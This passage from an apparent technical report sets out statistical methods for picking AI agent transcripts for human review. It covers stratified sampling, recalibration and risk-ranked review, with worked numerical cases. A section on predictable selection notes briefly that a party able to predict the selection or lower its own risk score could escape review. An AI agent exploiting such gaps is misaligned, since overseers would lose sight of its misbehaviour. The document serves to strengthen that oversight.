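In case A, reviewers who examined only the high band would find problems in 20% of it, which matches the claimed rate. The organisation would conclude that the score was accurate and expect 389 problems in a pool that holds 470. In case B, the reviewers would find problems in 5% of the high band. If the organisation then divided every claimed rate by four, it would expect about 97 problems in a pool that holds 590. Retraining the score on these verdicts wouldn't help, because the training data would also lack the problems outside the high band.

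Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan of 500 patients gives 100 abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling up each group's biopsy results to all its patients gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

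Researchers often overlook verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it unrecognised in 26% of 145 studies, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. According to *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), correcting it requires knowing why some cases were verified and others were not. An organisation knows this if it draws its own random sample.

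Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, use such a design for medical records. They review every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the others, then weight the results. In their simulations, unweighted estimates overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.

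Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise, because the result depends on a few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, two of the 40 patients with normal scans had the disease. Finding only one would have raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%.

Tang and colleagues measured the same effect on real records. They had reviewed the charts of all 2,503 patients in one comparison, so they knew that their algorithm caught 63% of breast cancer recurrences within three years. They then repeatedly estimated that percentage as if they had reviewed only the flagged patients and 125 of the others. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from 45% to 87%. About 1.7% of the unflagged patients had a recurrence, which is seventeen times the rate of problems in the low band of case A.

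### What 500 reviews can reveal

Suppose the organisation spends its whole budget on a pilot, with 316 reviews in the low band, 140 in the middle band and 44 in the high band. This split would give the most precise estimate of the total in case A. The table gives the average number of problems reviewers would find.

| Risk band | Reviews | If the score were right | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
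| Low | 316 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 140 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| High | 44 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The pilot is a good test of the high band. If the true rate is the claimed 20%, 44 reviews will find three or fewer problems only about 1.5% of the time. If the rate is 5%, they will do so about 82% of the time, so the organisation can usually tell that the score is too high and replace 20% with a more accurate estimate. The middle band is harder to test because 2.8 expected problems are hard to distinguish from 1.4, but the pilot would still reveal a large error.

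In the low band, the chance of finding at least one problem in n reviews is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the true rate. In case A, p is 0.1% and the chance is 1 − 0.999^316, or 27%. So nearly three times in four, the organisation reviews 316 transcripts, finds nothing, and has no reason to doubt a score that is wrong by a factor of ten. A pilot of 100 reviews, split in the same proportions, would put 63 in the low band and find a problem there only 6% of the time.

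A 95% chance of finding at least one problem requires n reviews, where 0.999^n is at most 0.05. That is about 3,000 reviews, six times the whole budget. If reviews catch only 70% of the problems in the transcripts they cover, it takes about 4,300.

If 316 reviews find no problems, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the low band holds fewer than about 850 problem transcripts. This is a loose upper bound, because the scores predict only nine. Showing with the same confidence that there are no more than nine would take about 23,000 reviews without a problem.

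Case B is easier to detect, because there is a 79% chance of finding at least one problem in 316 reviews. Finding even one would be good evidence against the score, since the chance of that would be only 3% if the claimed rate were right. But it wouldn't show how wrong the score is, because one problem in 316 reviews is compatible with anything from fewer than ten to more than 1,500 problems in the band. Reviewers would also have to confirm the problem carefully, because with a specificity of 99% they would raise about three false alarms in 316 reviews.

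A pilot can thus correct the claimed rates for the upper bands, but seldom the rate for the lowest band, which contains 90% of the transcripts. Any selection method that uses the claimed rate for the lowest band therefore relies on a number that the organisation has hardly tested.

### The scanner study

Mohl and colleagues met the same difficulty on real agent transcripts when they studied whether language models could find flaws in agentic benchmarks, which are tests that take an agent many steps to complete. They built scanners for four flaws: access to the correct answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear requirements for the answer's format. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded transcripts from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

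Mohl and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed about 100 transcripts in which human graders had confirmed the flaw to estimate a scanner's sensitivity within about 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contained the flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 to find that many. To reduce the reading, they sampled transcripts based on whether the scanner had flagged them, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged from each benchmark. They then used inverse-probability weighting to correct for the uneven selection.

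Human reviewers completed 742 reviews on the test set and still fell short of 100 positives for every flaw. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Flaw | Scanned | Reviewed | Verified positives | Sensitivity, GPT-5.4 | Sensitivity, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
| Unclear answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
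| Open to guessing | 256 | 79 | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Broken tools | 895 | 167 | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

The study has only ten positives for broken tools, so the GPT-5.4 scanner could be missing more than half of these flaws or none of them. The study is more useful for comparing the two models, which differ widely on some flaws even though they had the same instructions.

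Weighting also lowers GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to unclear answer formats from 70% to 25%. The model flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts in which people confirmed this flaw, but reviewers read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each miss they found represented many others.

Even these intervals may be too optimistic. The graders of the test set could see the scanner's output, which may have biased their verdicts towards it, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that people may have overlooked some flaws. The flaws were also more common than the problems in the worked case. By the weighted figures, roughly one transcript in eight gave the agent access to the answer, while case A's overall problem rate is 0.47%. At that rate, finding 100 problem transcripts by random review would take about 21,000 reviews.

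The test set also included a benchmark made up of conversations between a customer and an agent. None of the benchmarks used to develop the scanners contained such conversations, and GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary remarks by the customer for leaked answers.

### Recalibration

Recalibration uses the reviewers' verdicts to replace each score with a more realistic rate. Logistic recalibration fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

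new rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the log-odds of the claimed rate, that is, the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. With a = 0 and b = 1, nothing changes. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes the scores less extreme, which is the usual remedy for overconfidence.

Isotonic recalibration assumes only that the rate never falls as the score rises. It starts from the rates that reviewers found, and wherever the rate does fall, it merges neighbouring scores and gives them their average rate. It can follow an irregular pattern that a logistic curve would miss, but it needs more verdicts to do so reliably.

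Both methods can correct the scores in the upper bands, where reviewers find enough problems to learn from. They handle the low band badly in different ways. A logistic curve extrapolates to the low band from the upper ones. In case B, a curve fitted to the true rates for the middle and high bands would predict a rate of 0.03% for the low band, or about 27 problems where there are 450. In case A, the scores in the upper bands are already right, so the curve would leave the predicted rate for the low band at 0.01%.

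Isotonic recalibration follows the data too closely. If 316 reviews of the low band find no problems, it lowers the rate there to zero, which is even further from the truth than the original figure. Tang and colleagues avoid zeros when they plan their samples by adding half a case to the number of problems found and one to the number of reviews, which here would give 0.5/317, or about 0.16%. That is close to the true rate in case A by coincidence. When reviews find no problems, the result depends only on the formula and the sample size, so it is only a cautious placeholder.

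Neither method improves the ranking. A logistic curve with a positive b keeps every transcript in the same order, and isotonic recalibration keeps the order or creates ties. In case B, perfect recalibration would raise the expected number of problems from 389 to 590, but the 500 highest-scoring transcripts would still contain only about 25 of them. A better ranking requires a score based on more information. Mohammadi's reply-only judge received the same text whether or not the agent had skipped the eligibility check, so no adjustment of its scores could have separated the two runs.

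## Reviewing the highest scores first

The usual way to use a risk score is to sort the transcripts by it and review from the top until the budget runs out. If the aim is to find as many problem transcripts as possible and the score correctly ranks transcripts by their chance of containing a problem, no other selection does better. The expected number found is the sum of the reviewed transcripts' chances. Replacing a reviewed transcript that has a 3% chance with an unreviewed one that has a 5% chance adds 0.02 to that number. The selection is the best possible when no such replacement remains.

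This method doesn't require calibrated scores, because the selection depends only on which transcripts rank above the cut-off. If the top 500 are reviewed, reordering them doesn't change which transcripts get a review.

In the worked case, the high band holds 1,000 transcripts, twice the review budget. If the score can't separate transcripts within the band, reviewing 500 of them finds about 100 problems in case A and 25 in case B, while reviewing a random sample of the whole pool finds two or three. The method works well even in case B, where the score is badly wrong, because the high band's true problem rate of 5% is still the highest of the three bands. Random sampling would find more only if the top 500 had a lower problem rate than the whole pool. Positive verdicts are also correct far more often in the high band than in a random sample.

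### Below the cut-off

The 99,000 transcripts outside the high band have no chance of review. They contain 270 of the 470 problems in case A and 540 of the 590 in case B. But the reviewers would find the same number of problems if those transcripts contained none, or 10,000, so the organisation can't estimate the total number of problem transcripts or put an upper limit on it.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) explains how financial auditors can put an upper limit on undetected overstatement. They audit transactions in decreasing order of reported value and stop when the rest make up a small enough share of the total. If the unaudited transactions account for 2% of the total reported value, and no transaction can be overstated by more than its reported value, the remaining overstatement is at most 2% of the total. This works because the auditors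 know how much reported value is left, whereas an organisation with a risk score has only an estimate of how many problems are left. The estimated rate in the low band is 0.01%, or nine problems, but case B has 450 there. Even in finance, auditors who accept a small chance of error, such as 1%, can stop much earlier by sampling at random.

To estimate how much a cut-off could have missed, the organisation has to review a sample of the transcripts below it. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of those transcripts contain a problem takes about 3,000 reviews that find none, the same number as for testing the low band. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the general rule for systems that shortlist candidates: a limit of ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε reviews of the excluded items.

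An organisation that wants limits for ten possible cut-offs, with 95% confidence in all ten together, needs about 5.3/ε sampled transcripts for each. Sampling only the transcripts below the cut-off takes fewer samples than sampling the whole pool, but only about half a percent fewer here, because 99.5% of the transcripts are below the cut-off.

### Capture curves

A capture curve shows what share of all problems reviewers would reach as the budget grows. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculated these curves for comparisons in which people rated two AI responses on four criteria, then chose a winner or called a tie. A simple rule predicted the winner from the ratings and gave 26,710 verdicts. In 487 of them, it picked the response the person had rejected. Including verdicts where the person had called a tie brings the number of errors to 2,035.

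Pan and colleagues compared several ways of ordering the verdicts for review. One started with the verdicts where the ratings favoured the winner by the smallest margin. Another used a risk score learned from 18,674 earlier verdicts, with a separate version for each kind of error. The table shows some of their results alongside the worked case. Reviewing in random order would catch the same share of the errors as the share of verdicts reviewed.

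| Share reviewed | Case A | Case B | Opposite winner, learned score | Opposite winner, smallest margin | All errors, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 8% | 13% | 3% | 4% |
| 2% | 47% | 10% | 27% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 60% | 15% | 43% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 81% | 24% | 60% | 32% | 37% |
| 20% | 83% | 32% | 76% | 64% | 61% |

At the smallest budget, 1%, the learned score captures 4% of errors of the broader kind and 13% of the opposite winners. Much of the difference arises because there are more errors of the broader kind. The budget allows 267 reviews, so even a perfect ranking could capture only 13% of the 2,035 broader errors, compared with 55% of the 487 opposite winners. The learned score's 267 reviews would still find more of the broader errors, about 77 against 64. A team that wants to find problems should therefore look at the number found per review as well as the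 share captured.

Tied scores explain another difference. The ratings allow only a few possible margins, so thousands of verdicts share the smallest one. Pan and colleagues assume a random draw among these, so the share of errors caught then rises in a straight line, by about 3.2 percentage points for each 1% of verdicts reviewed. The learned score gives some of these verdicts different scores, and reviewing them in that order catches more errors early on.

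This advantage is largest when the budget is small. In 2,222 of the verdicts, two criteria favoured the winner, one opposed it and one was tied. Reviewing all of these would capture 54% of the opposite winners, as many as the learned score captures with the same number of reviews. With only 267 reviews, the learned score captures twice as many. The worked case's budget covers 0.5% of the pool, so a score that could separate transcripts within the high band would be valuable there.

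Pan and colleagues could draw these curves because they knew the person's choice for every comparison. An organisation with 500 reviews has to estimate its curve from a random sample. The errors in the study may also have been easier to predict than hidden misbehaviour, because the rule and the risk score both used the person's own ratings.

### When the riskiest transcript is not the most useful

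A transcript with a high risk score may not be worth a costly review. If server logs have already confirmed that an agent broke into a system, activation-based review may add little, while reviewing a less suspicious transcript might lead to withdrawing another agent's access. Reviewing the highest scores first can also waste reviews on near-duplicates. In the Hugging Face case, a score that reacted to the agents' message board could have filled all 500 reviews with transcripts from a single incident.

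Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking items by

review value = risk × what a reviewer can change × impact / cost.

The second factor, what a reviewer can change, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the available evidence shows what is wrong and there is one clear way to correct it. Suppose two transcripts have the same impact and cost. One has a 90% risk but scores 0.1 on this factor, and the other has a 30% risk and scores 0.8. Their review values are 0.09 and 0.24, so reviewers should read the 30% risk transcript first.

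Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had made half the answers wrong by altering them in known ways, such as changing a number or overstating a conclusion's scope. They set the cost to 1 for every answer and assigned the other factors by type of error. The table gives the results when reviewers could check 20% of the answers.

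| Order of review | Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | Share of wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The first measure hardly changed because it had almost no room to. Reviewers could check 144 answers and 360 were wrong, so at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Nearly all the answers reviewed under either ranking were wrong, but the two rankings led to different wrong answers being reviewed. The evidence could correct about 43 of those selected by the risk-only ranking and about 102 of those selected by the review-value ranking.

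Despite that gain, the review-value ranking left every overstated scope unreviewed in one run, compared with only 7% of the altered numbers, although Park and colleagues had rated overstated scope as twice as serious. Weighted by severity, the harm from unreviewed errors rose from 0.549 to 0.668. A ranking that favours easy corrections can leave serious problems unreviewed because they are hard to correct, and those may matter most to an organisation looking for deliberate misbehaviour.

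The experiment's design also favours the formula. Park and colleagues chose the values for what a reviewer can change, and both those values and the rules for counting a correction depend on the type of error. When they raised the two components of those values by 0.2, the formula lost its advantage, leaving 0.888 of wrong answers uncorrected compared with 0.881 for risk alone. The advantage remained when errors were rarer, with 5% of answers wrong. The two rankings then left almost the same share unreviewed, but the formula left 0.551 uncorrected compared with 0.632 for risk alone.

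Calibration matters again once the formula multiplies risk by other factors. In case B, the scores imply rates of 20% for the high band and 2% for the middle band, but the true rates are 5% and 1%. Suppose a middle-band transcript has eight times the impact of a high-band one. The high-band transcript ranks first under the implied rates, with a value of 0.20 against 0.16, but the middle-band transcript ranks first under the true rates, with 0.08 against 0.05. An organisation that wants to use the formula should first recalibrate the scores in the upper bands, where a pilot can do so.

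Dividing risk by review time has a similar effect on long transcripts. Other things being equal, a transcript that takes eleven hours to review needs eleven times the risk of a one-hour transcript to be equally worth reviewing. This lets reviewers cover more transcripts in the same time, but it moves long runs down the list, where they may never be reviewed.

### Predictable selection and random audits

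Reviewing the highest scores first works less well when the party under review can predict the selection or influence the score. The evidence comes from firms and local governments. It applies to AI agents, or to the teams that build them, only if they can learn how the selection works and adjust to it.

In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms cluster just below that threshold to avoid stricter enforcement. An earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, estimates that these firms reduce their reported revenue by an average of €101,000, or 1.7%, so a small change in reported revenue is enough to escape closer monitoring.

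A predictable schedule creates the same incentive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured particulate pollution at many sites every sixth day and published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite data from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and over 7% lower where recent levels were close to the legal limit. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such gap. Local governments were also 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days.

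The EPA Office of Inspector General later found a similar pattern in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when sites on a three-day schedule were offline. It was also about 4% higher when daily sites were offline, so the published schedule may not explain the whole gap. The inspectors did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site. They recommended restricting access to the schedule and checking sites against other pollution measurements, and the EPA agreed.

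Secrecy is a weak defence, because anyone who sees a monitor running can work out a three-day cycle. A random draw remains unpredictable even if everyone knows the rule. It also gives those below a cut-off some chance of an audit, which reduces the benefit of staying there. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which studies how the US tax authority chooses audits, also argues for some randomness, because people who know they won't be audited may stop complying. Its method already samples partly at random to make estimates about the whole population, so any deterrence would be an extra benefit. But the paper describes the evidence that audits deter evasion as mixed.

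The random share has to be large enough to stop gaming. In the model in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), gaming stops when the gain from it is no more than the probability of an audit times the penalty. Suppose the organisation in the worked case reviews the 400 highest scores and draws the other 100 reviews at random from the remaining transcripts. It loses about 20 finds in case A, and each remaining transcript has about a 0.1% chance of review. By this rule, the penalty would have to be roughly 1,000 times the gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) reaches a similarly discouraging result. Below a certain budget, everyone misreports as the highest type, and the auditor's best strategy is to audit only those reports.

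Tax theory therefore sometimes favours a cut-off even though firms will exploit it. Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, assume that a caught firm pays a penalty of π for each unit of tax it evaded. Evading one unit saves one unit but carries an expected penalty of π times the chance of an audit, so a chance of 1/π is just enough to deter it. If π is two, deterring every firm requires auditing half of them. An authority that can't afford this does best to audit firms that report profits below a cut-off at that rate, and to audit no others. Firms with profits above the cut-off then report exactly the cut-off. Spreading the same audits evenly would be worse, because every firm's chance of an audit would be too low to deter it. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, likewise derive conditions under which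 disclosing a threshold improves on a flat, undisclosed audit rule.

These cut-offs work because they concentrate audits on the low reports that evaders would otherwise submit. Highest-first selection instead leaves low scores unaudited, so a party that can lower its own score could avoid review.

Hämäläinen and colleagues also consider information that firms supply about themselves, such as whether an expense counts as research. If the authority audits one category less strictly, firms can move into it by changing a label. To prevent this, the authority has to verify the label wherever it doesn't audit the profit, up to the highest cut-off used for any category. Without these checks, using the labels to target audits can do worse than ignoring them. A risk score that relies on an agent's own account of its work has the same weakness.

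Randomness is useful among high scores too. In the worked case, only half of the high band gets a review. If reviewers took tied transcripts in a fixed order, such as by file name, that half would be predictable. A random draw gives each of the 1,000 transcripts a 50% chance of review. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* studies how to maintain such a target probability when auditors can respond to red flags. Its method, a form of simple random sampling, needs nearly the smallest budget possible under any rule when there are enough inspectees.

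## Stratified sampling by risk band

Reviewing the highest-scoring transcripts first leaves most of the pool with no chance of review. Stratified sampling divides the pool into bands by risk score and draws a random sample from each band. The organisation can still review high-scoring transcripts far more often than the rest, and it can also estimate how many problems the whole pool contains.

### The procedure

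The organisation first chooses what to sample: single actions, whole runs or groups of linked runs. Sampling actions locates a problem precisely, but a reviewer usually has to read the earlier steps to judge an action, so each review takes nearly as much work as reviewing the whole run. Whole runs are the natural choice when agents work separately. When agents work together, one may find a password and another may use it, so a reviewer has to see both transcripts to understand what happened. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose auditing whether AI developers' staff understand the research that AI does for them. Their unit is a "contribution", which is defined by its purpose and can span hundreds of agent runs.

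The organisation then sorts the transcripts into bands by risk score and by anything else it knows about all of them, such as the agent's permissions. In the worked case, splitting each of the three bands by whether the agent could move money would give six. Permissions are useful here because they are recorded facts, which hold even when the risk score is wrong. Every transcript must belong to exactly one band, and the organisation must fix the bands and count the transcripts in each before the first review. Transcripts that the scorer failed to rate can have their own band.

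Each extra band leaves fewer reviews for the others. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using answers that people had already graded. In one dataset, dividing each of four task groups into ten score bands made 40 bands, and with a budget of 100 human verdicts, 30 bands received only two each. Five bands per group gave a smaller error. In practice, every band needs at least two reviews so that the sampling error can be estimated, as Cochran notes in the standard textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977).

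Finally, the organisation sets a number of reviews for each band, draws that many transcripts at random within it, and calculates

estimated total = sum over bands of N_h × x_h / n_h,

where N_h is the number of transcripts in band h, n_h is the number reviewed and x_h is the number of problems found. This is inverse-probability weighting, since every transcript in the band has the same chance of review, n_h/N_h. With 316 reviews in the low band, 140 in the middle band and 44 in the high band, a problem counts as about 285, 64 or 23 transcripts, depending on its band.

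The estimate stays unbiased however wrong the score is. In case A, reviewers find on average 0.316, 2.8 and 8.8 problems in the three bands. Multiplied by the weights, these give 90 + 180 + 200 = 470, the true total. In case B, they find on average 1.58, 1.4 and 2.2, which give 450 + 90 + 50 = 590, again the true total. The organisation uses the same weights in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which one it is in. A dangerous transcript with a low score ends up in the wrong band, but it still has a small chance of review there, and its large weight compensates for that small chance. The calculation relies on random draws, correct band sizes and correct verdicts. A bad score only makes the estimate less precise, though sometimes much less.

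### Four ways to divide the reviews

The standard error of the estimated total is

√(sum over bands of N_h² × S_h² / n_h), where S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h)

and p_h is the band's true problem rate. S_h, the spread, measures how much verdicts vary within the band. It is zero if the transcripts are all harmless or all problematic, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them have problems. For rare problems, it is close to the square root of the rate.

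| Allocation | Reviews per band | What the organisation must know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same number in each | Nothing |
| Proportional | In proportion to N_h | Band sizes |
| Neyman | In proportion to N_h × S_h | Band sizes and spreads |
| Cost-adjusted | In proportion to N_h × S_h / √c_h | Also the cost of a review, c_h |

*TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the third rule to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and to Cochran's textbook. One more review in band h lowers the squared standard error by about N_h²S_h²/n_h². If this gain is larger in one band than in another, moving a review to the band with the larger gain improves the estimate. No move helps once N_h × S_h / n_h is the same in every band, so n_h should be proportional to N_h × S_h. When reviews in some bands take longer, the organisation should compare the gain per hour instead, which makes n_h proportional to N_h ×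 S_h divided by the square root of the time each review takes.

In case A, N_h × S_h is about 2,845 for the low band, 1,260 for the middle band and 400 for the high band. Neyman allocation therefore assigns them 63%, 28% and 9% of the reviews. The table compares this allocation with other ways of dividing 500 reviews.

| Allocation | Low, middle, high | Standard error, case A | Standard error, case B | Problems found, A | Problems found, B |
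|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no bands | – | 306 | 342 | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional | 450, 45, 5 | 292 | 342 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal | 167, 167, 166 | 243 | 496 | 37 | 11 |
| Neyman, claimed rates | 176, 246, 78 | 233 | 483 | 21 | 7 |
| Neyman, true rates of case A | 316, 140, 44 | 201 | 367 | 12 | 5 |
| Neyman, true rates of case B | 425, 60, 15 | 237 | 334 | 5 | 3 |

In case A, every way of allocating reviews across the bands gives a lower standard error than a simple random sample. The best one reduces it from 306 to 201, and a simple random sample would need about 1,150 reviews to match that. It also finds about 12 problems, compared with two for a random sample and 100 for reviewing the highest scores first. Proportional allocation helps little because it gives the high band only five reviews, so each problem found there counts as 200 in the estimate.

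If the organisation keeps the allocation of 316, 140 and 44 reviews but case B is true, the standard error is 367, higher than the 342 for a sample that ignores the score. The low band then accounts for 95% of the squared error. Equal allocation is even worse because it gives that band only a third of the reviews.

But the organisation doesn't know the true rates in either case. If it puts the claimed rates into Neyman's formula, the low band looks almost uniform and gets only 176 reviews. The organisation would expect a standard error of about 114, but the real one is 233 in case A and 483 in case B. An overconfident score therefore moves reviews away from the band where most of the undetected problems are and makes the plan look far more precise than it is.

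### What a wrong allocation costs

Suppose b_h is the best number of reviews for band h and the organisation makes n_h instead, with the same total n. The squared standard error is then larger than the minimum by a factor of

1 + (1/n) × sum over bands of (n_h − b_h)² / n_h.

Because the differences are squared, small ones add little error. Dividing the reviews in case A as 280, 160 and 60 gives a standard error of 204, compared with the minimum of 201. Large differences add much more, especially in a band that contributes much of the error. In case B, the allocation based on the claimed rates assigns 176 reviews to the low band when 425 would be best, and the squared error more than doubles. Because of the division by n_h, reviewing too few transcripts in a band also adds more error than reviewing too many by the same number.

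Financial auditors face a similar problem, because they know the recorded amounts but not how much the errors in them vary. Roberts (1983), in *Stratified Sampling Using a Stochastic Model*, plans an audit of 10,000 items worth $4 million in four strata. Using the spread of the recorded amounts instead of the spread of the expected errors moves about 15% of the sample between strata and raises the required size from 125 items to 518. The formula above implies that this shift alone would require only about 12% more items, so most of the increase comes from calculating the sample size with the wrong spread.

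Roberts also warns that auditors often find very few errors in a sample, which makes the spread hard to estimate. He suggests planning with an upper limit on the spread, derived from the worst case, in which every item with an error is overstated by its full amount. An organisation could likewise plan for the highest problem rate it considers plausible in the low band. If it chose 0.5% and also got the other two rates of case B right, it would make 425, 60 and 15 reviews. The standard error would then be 237 in case A and 334 in case B, lower than random sampling gives in either case.

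A rougher compromise of 400 reviews in the low band, 80 in the middle band and 20 in the high band does about as well, with a standard error of 219 in case A and 336 in case B. For an organisation that mainly wants to estimate the total and distrusts its low scores, this plan is better than either Neyman allocation from the claimed rates or equal allocation. But it finds only about six problems in case A, so it is a poor plan for a team that mainly wants to find them. An organisation can also adjust the number of reviews in each band after a pilot.

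The cost-adjusted rule determines how much less often to review long transcripts. The team had 1,000 working hours, and 90% of transcripts took one hour each to review while the rest took eleven. If both kinds have case A's overall problem rate, a long transcript should have 1/√11, or about 30%, of a short one's chance of review. The team would then review about 731 short transcripts and 24 long ones, with a standard error of about 267, compared with 306 for a random sample that takes the same hours on average. If problems were eleven times as common in long transcripts, the larger spread among them would roughly offset their longer review time, and both kinds should have about the same chance of review.

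### Tests on language models' confidence

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested stratified sampling with badly calibrated scores. They asked language models multiple-choice questions and had each model state the probability, from 1% to 100%, that its answer was correct. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 percentage points, and the largest gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was 59.6 points.

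Choi and colleagues then simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. They sorted the answers into at most five confidence bands and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. For each budget and allocation, they drew 5,000 samples, estimated the accuracy from the sampled verdicts alone, and compared the estimates with the true accuracy of 80.54%. The average estimate was close to the true accuracy under every allocation. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, with 200 verdicts.

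| Allocation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 |
| Proportional | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true spreads | 2.41 |

By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would have an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation is therefore slightly better than random sampling, while equal allocation is much worse and would need about 3.4 times as many verdicts to match proportional allocation. Choi and colleagues call the last allocation "oracle" Neyman because an auditor could calculate it only by knowing the correct answers in advance, though that knowledge would have saved almost no verdicts here.

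Equal allocation does worse than proportional allocation in this test but better in case A. The condition in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) explains why. With two bands, proportional allocation is best when both have the same spread, and equal allocation is best when size times spread is the same in both. GPT-5.5's confidence scores were concentrated in a few bands, and bands with different accuracy rates have fairly similar spreads. A band with 60% correct answers has a spread of 0.49, and one with 90% has 0.30. The bands therefore differed more in size than in spread, and equal allocation used many of its verdicts on bands with few answers. In case A, the low band is 90 times the size of the high band but has only about a thirteenth of its spread, so the best allocation is closer to equal than to proportional.

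In a similar example, Cochran estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. He puts the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in a second. The standard error is 2,365 thousand people for a random sample, 1,372 thousand for proportional allocation and 1,044 thousand for equal allocation. The large cities vary much more in population, so the number of cities times the standard deviation is almost the same in both strata (about 3,710 and 3,590), and sampling 12 cities from each is nearly the best possible split.

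The audits by Choi and colleagues support the claim that miscalibrated scores don't bias a stratified estimate, but they are weaker evidence about rare problems. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, while the problem in case A occurs in only 0.47% of transcripts. The charts of the simulated audits also cover only GPT-5.5, not the models with the worst calibration.

Liu and colleagues covered more varied data. They replayed human evaluations from three sets of preference judgments and from 19 question-answering systems. For each system, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers. The reference method was proportional allocation over ten score bands. In the eight comparisons based on preferences, leaving out the bands raised the mean squared error by 7–62%. The advantage of using bands disappeared when they shuffled the scores at random, so it came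 from the information in the scores.

They next allocated the verdicts among the bands according to the spread that the scores implied, as an organisation does when it puts claimed rates into Neyman's formula. With 250 verdicts per system, this reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, scores in the system's highest band were nearly 1, which implied almost no spread, so the rule cut that band's sample from 25 answers to five. But people had accepted only 77% of the band's answers. Very confident scores also hide a great deal of variation in the low band of case B.

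Making the scores less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, usually by moving the allocation closer to proportional. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, which is sound advice for the common outcomes they studied. For rare problems, proportional allocation misses most of the possible gain, as case A shows. Some extra reviews of the upper bands are then worthwhile, as long as most of the budget still goes to the low band.

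*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead has a smaller model answer every test input ten times, then uses that model's uncertainty to form the strata and approximate the spread within each. The smaller model could also be confidently wrong, so an organisation should check this kind of proxy against verdicts on similar transcripts before relying on it.

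An allocation that improves most individual estimates can still make comparisons between systems less reliable. When Liu and colleagues used samples of 100 verdicts per system to choose the best of 19 systems, they chose the wrong one 14.2% of the time with the allocation based on score-implied spreads, compared with 10.1% with proportional allocation. An organisation that reviews transcripts to decide which of several agents is safest should therefore test its allocation on that decision, for instance by using past reviews.

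### How many reviews a language-model judge saves

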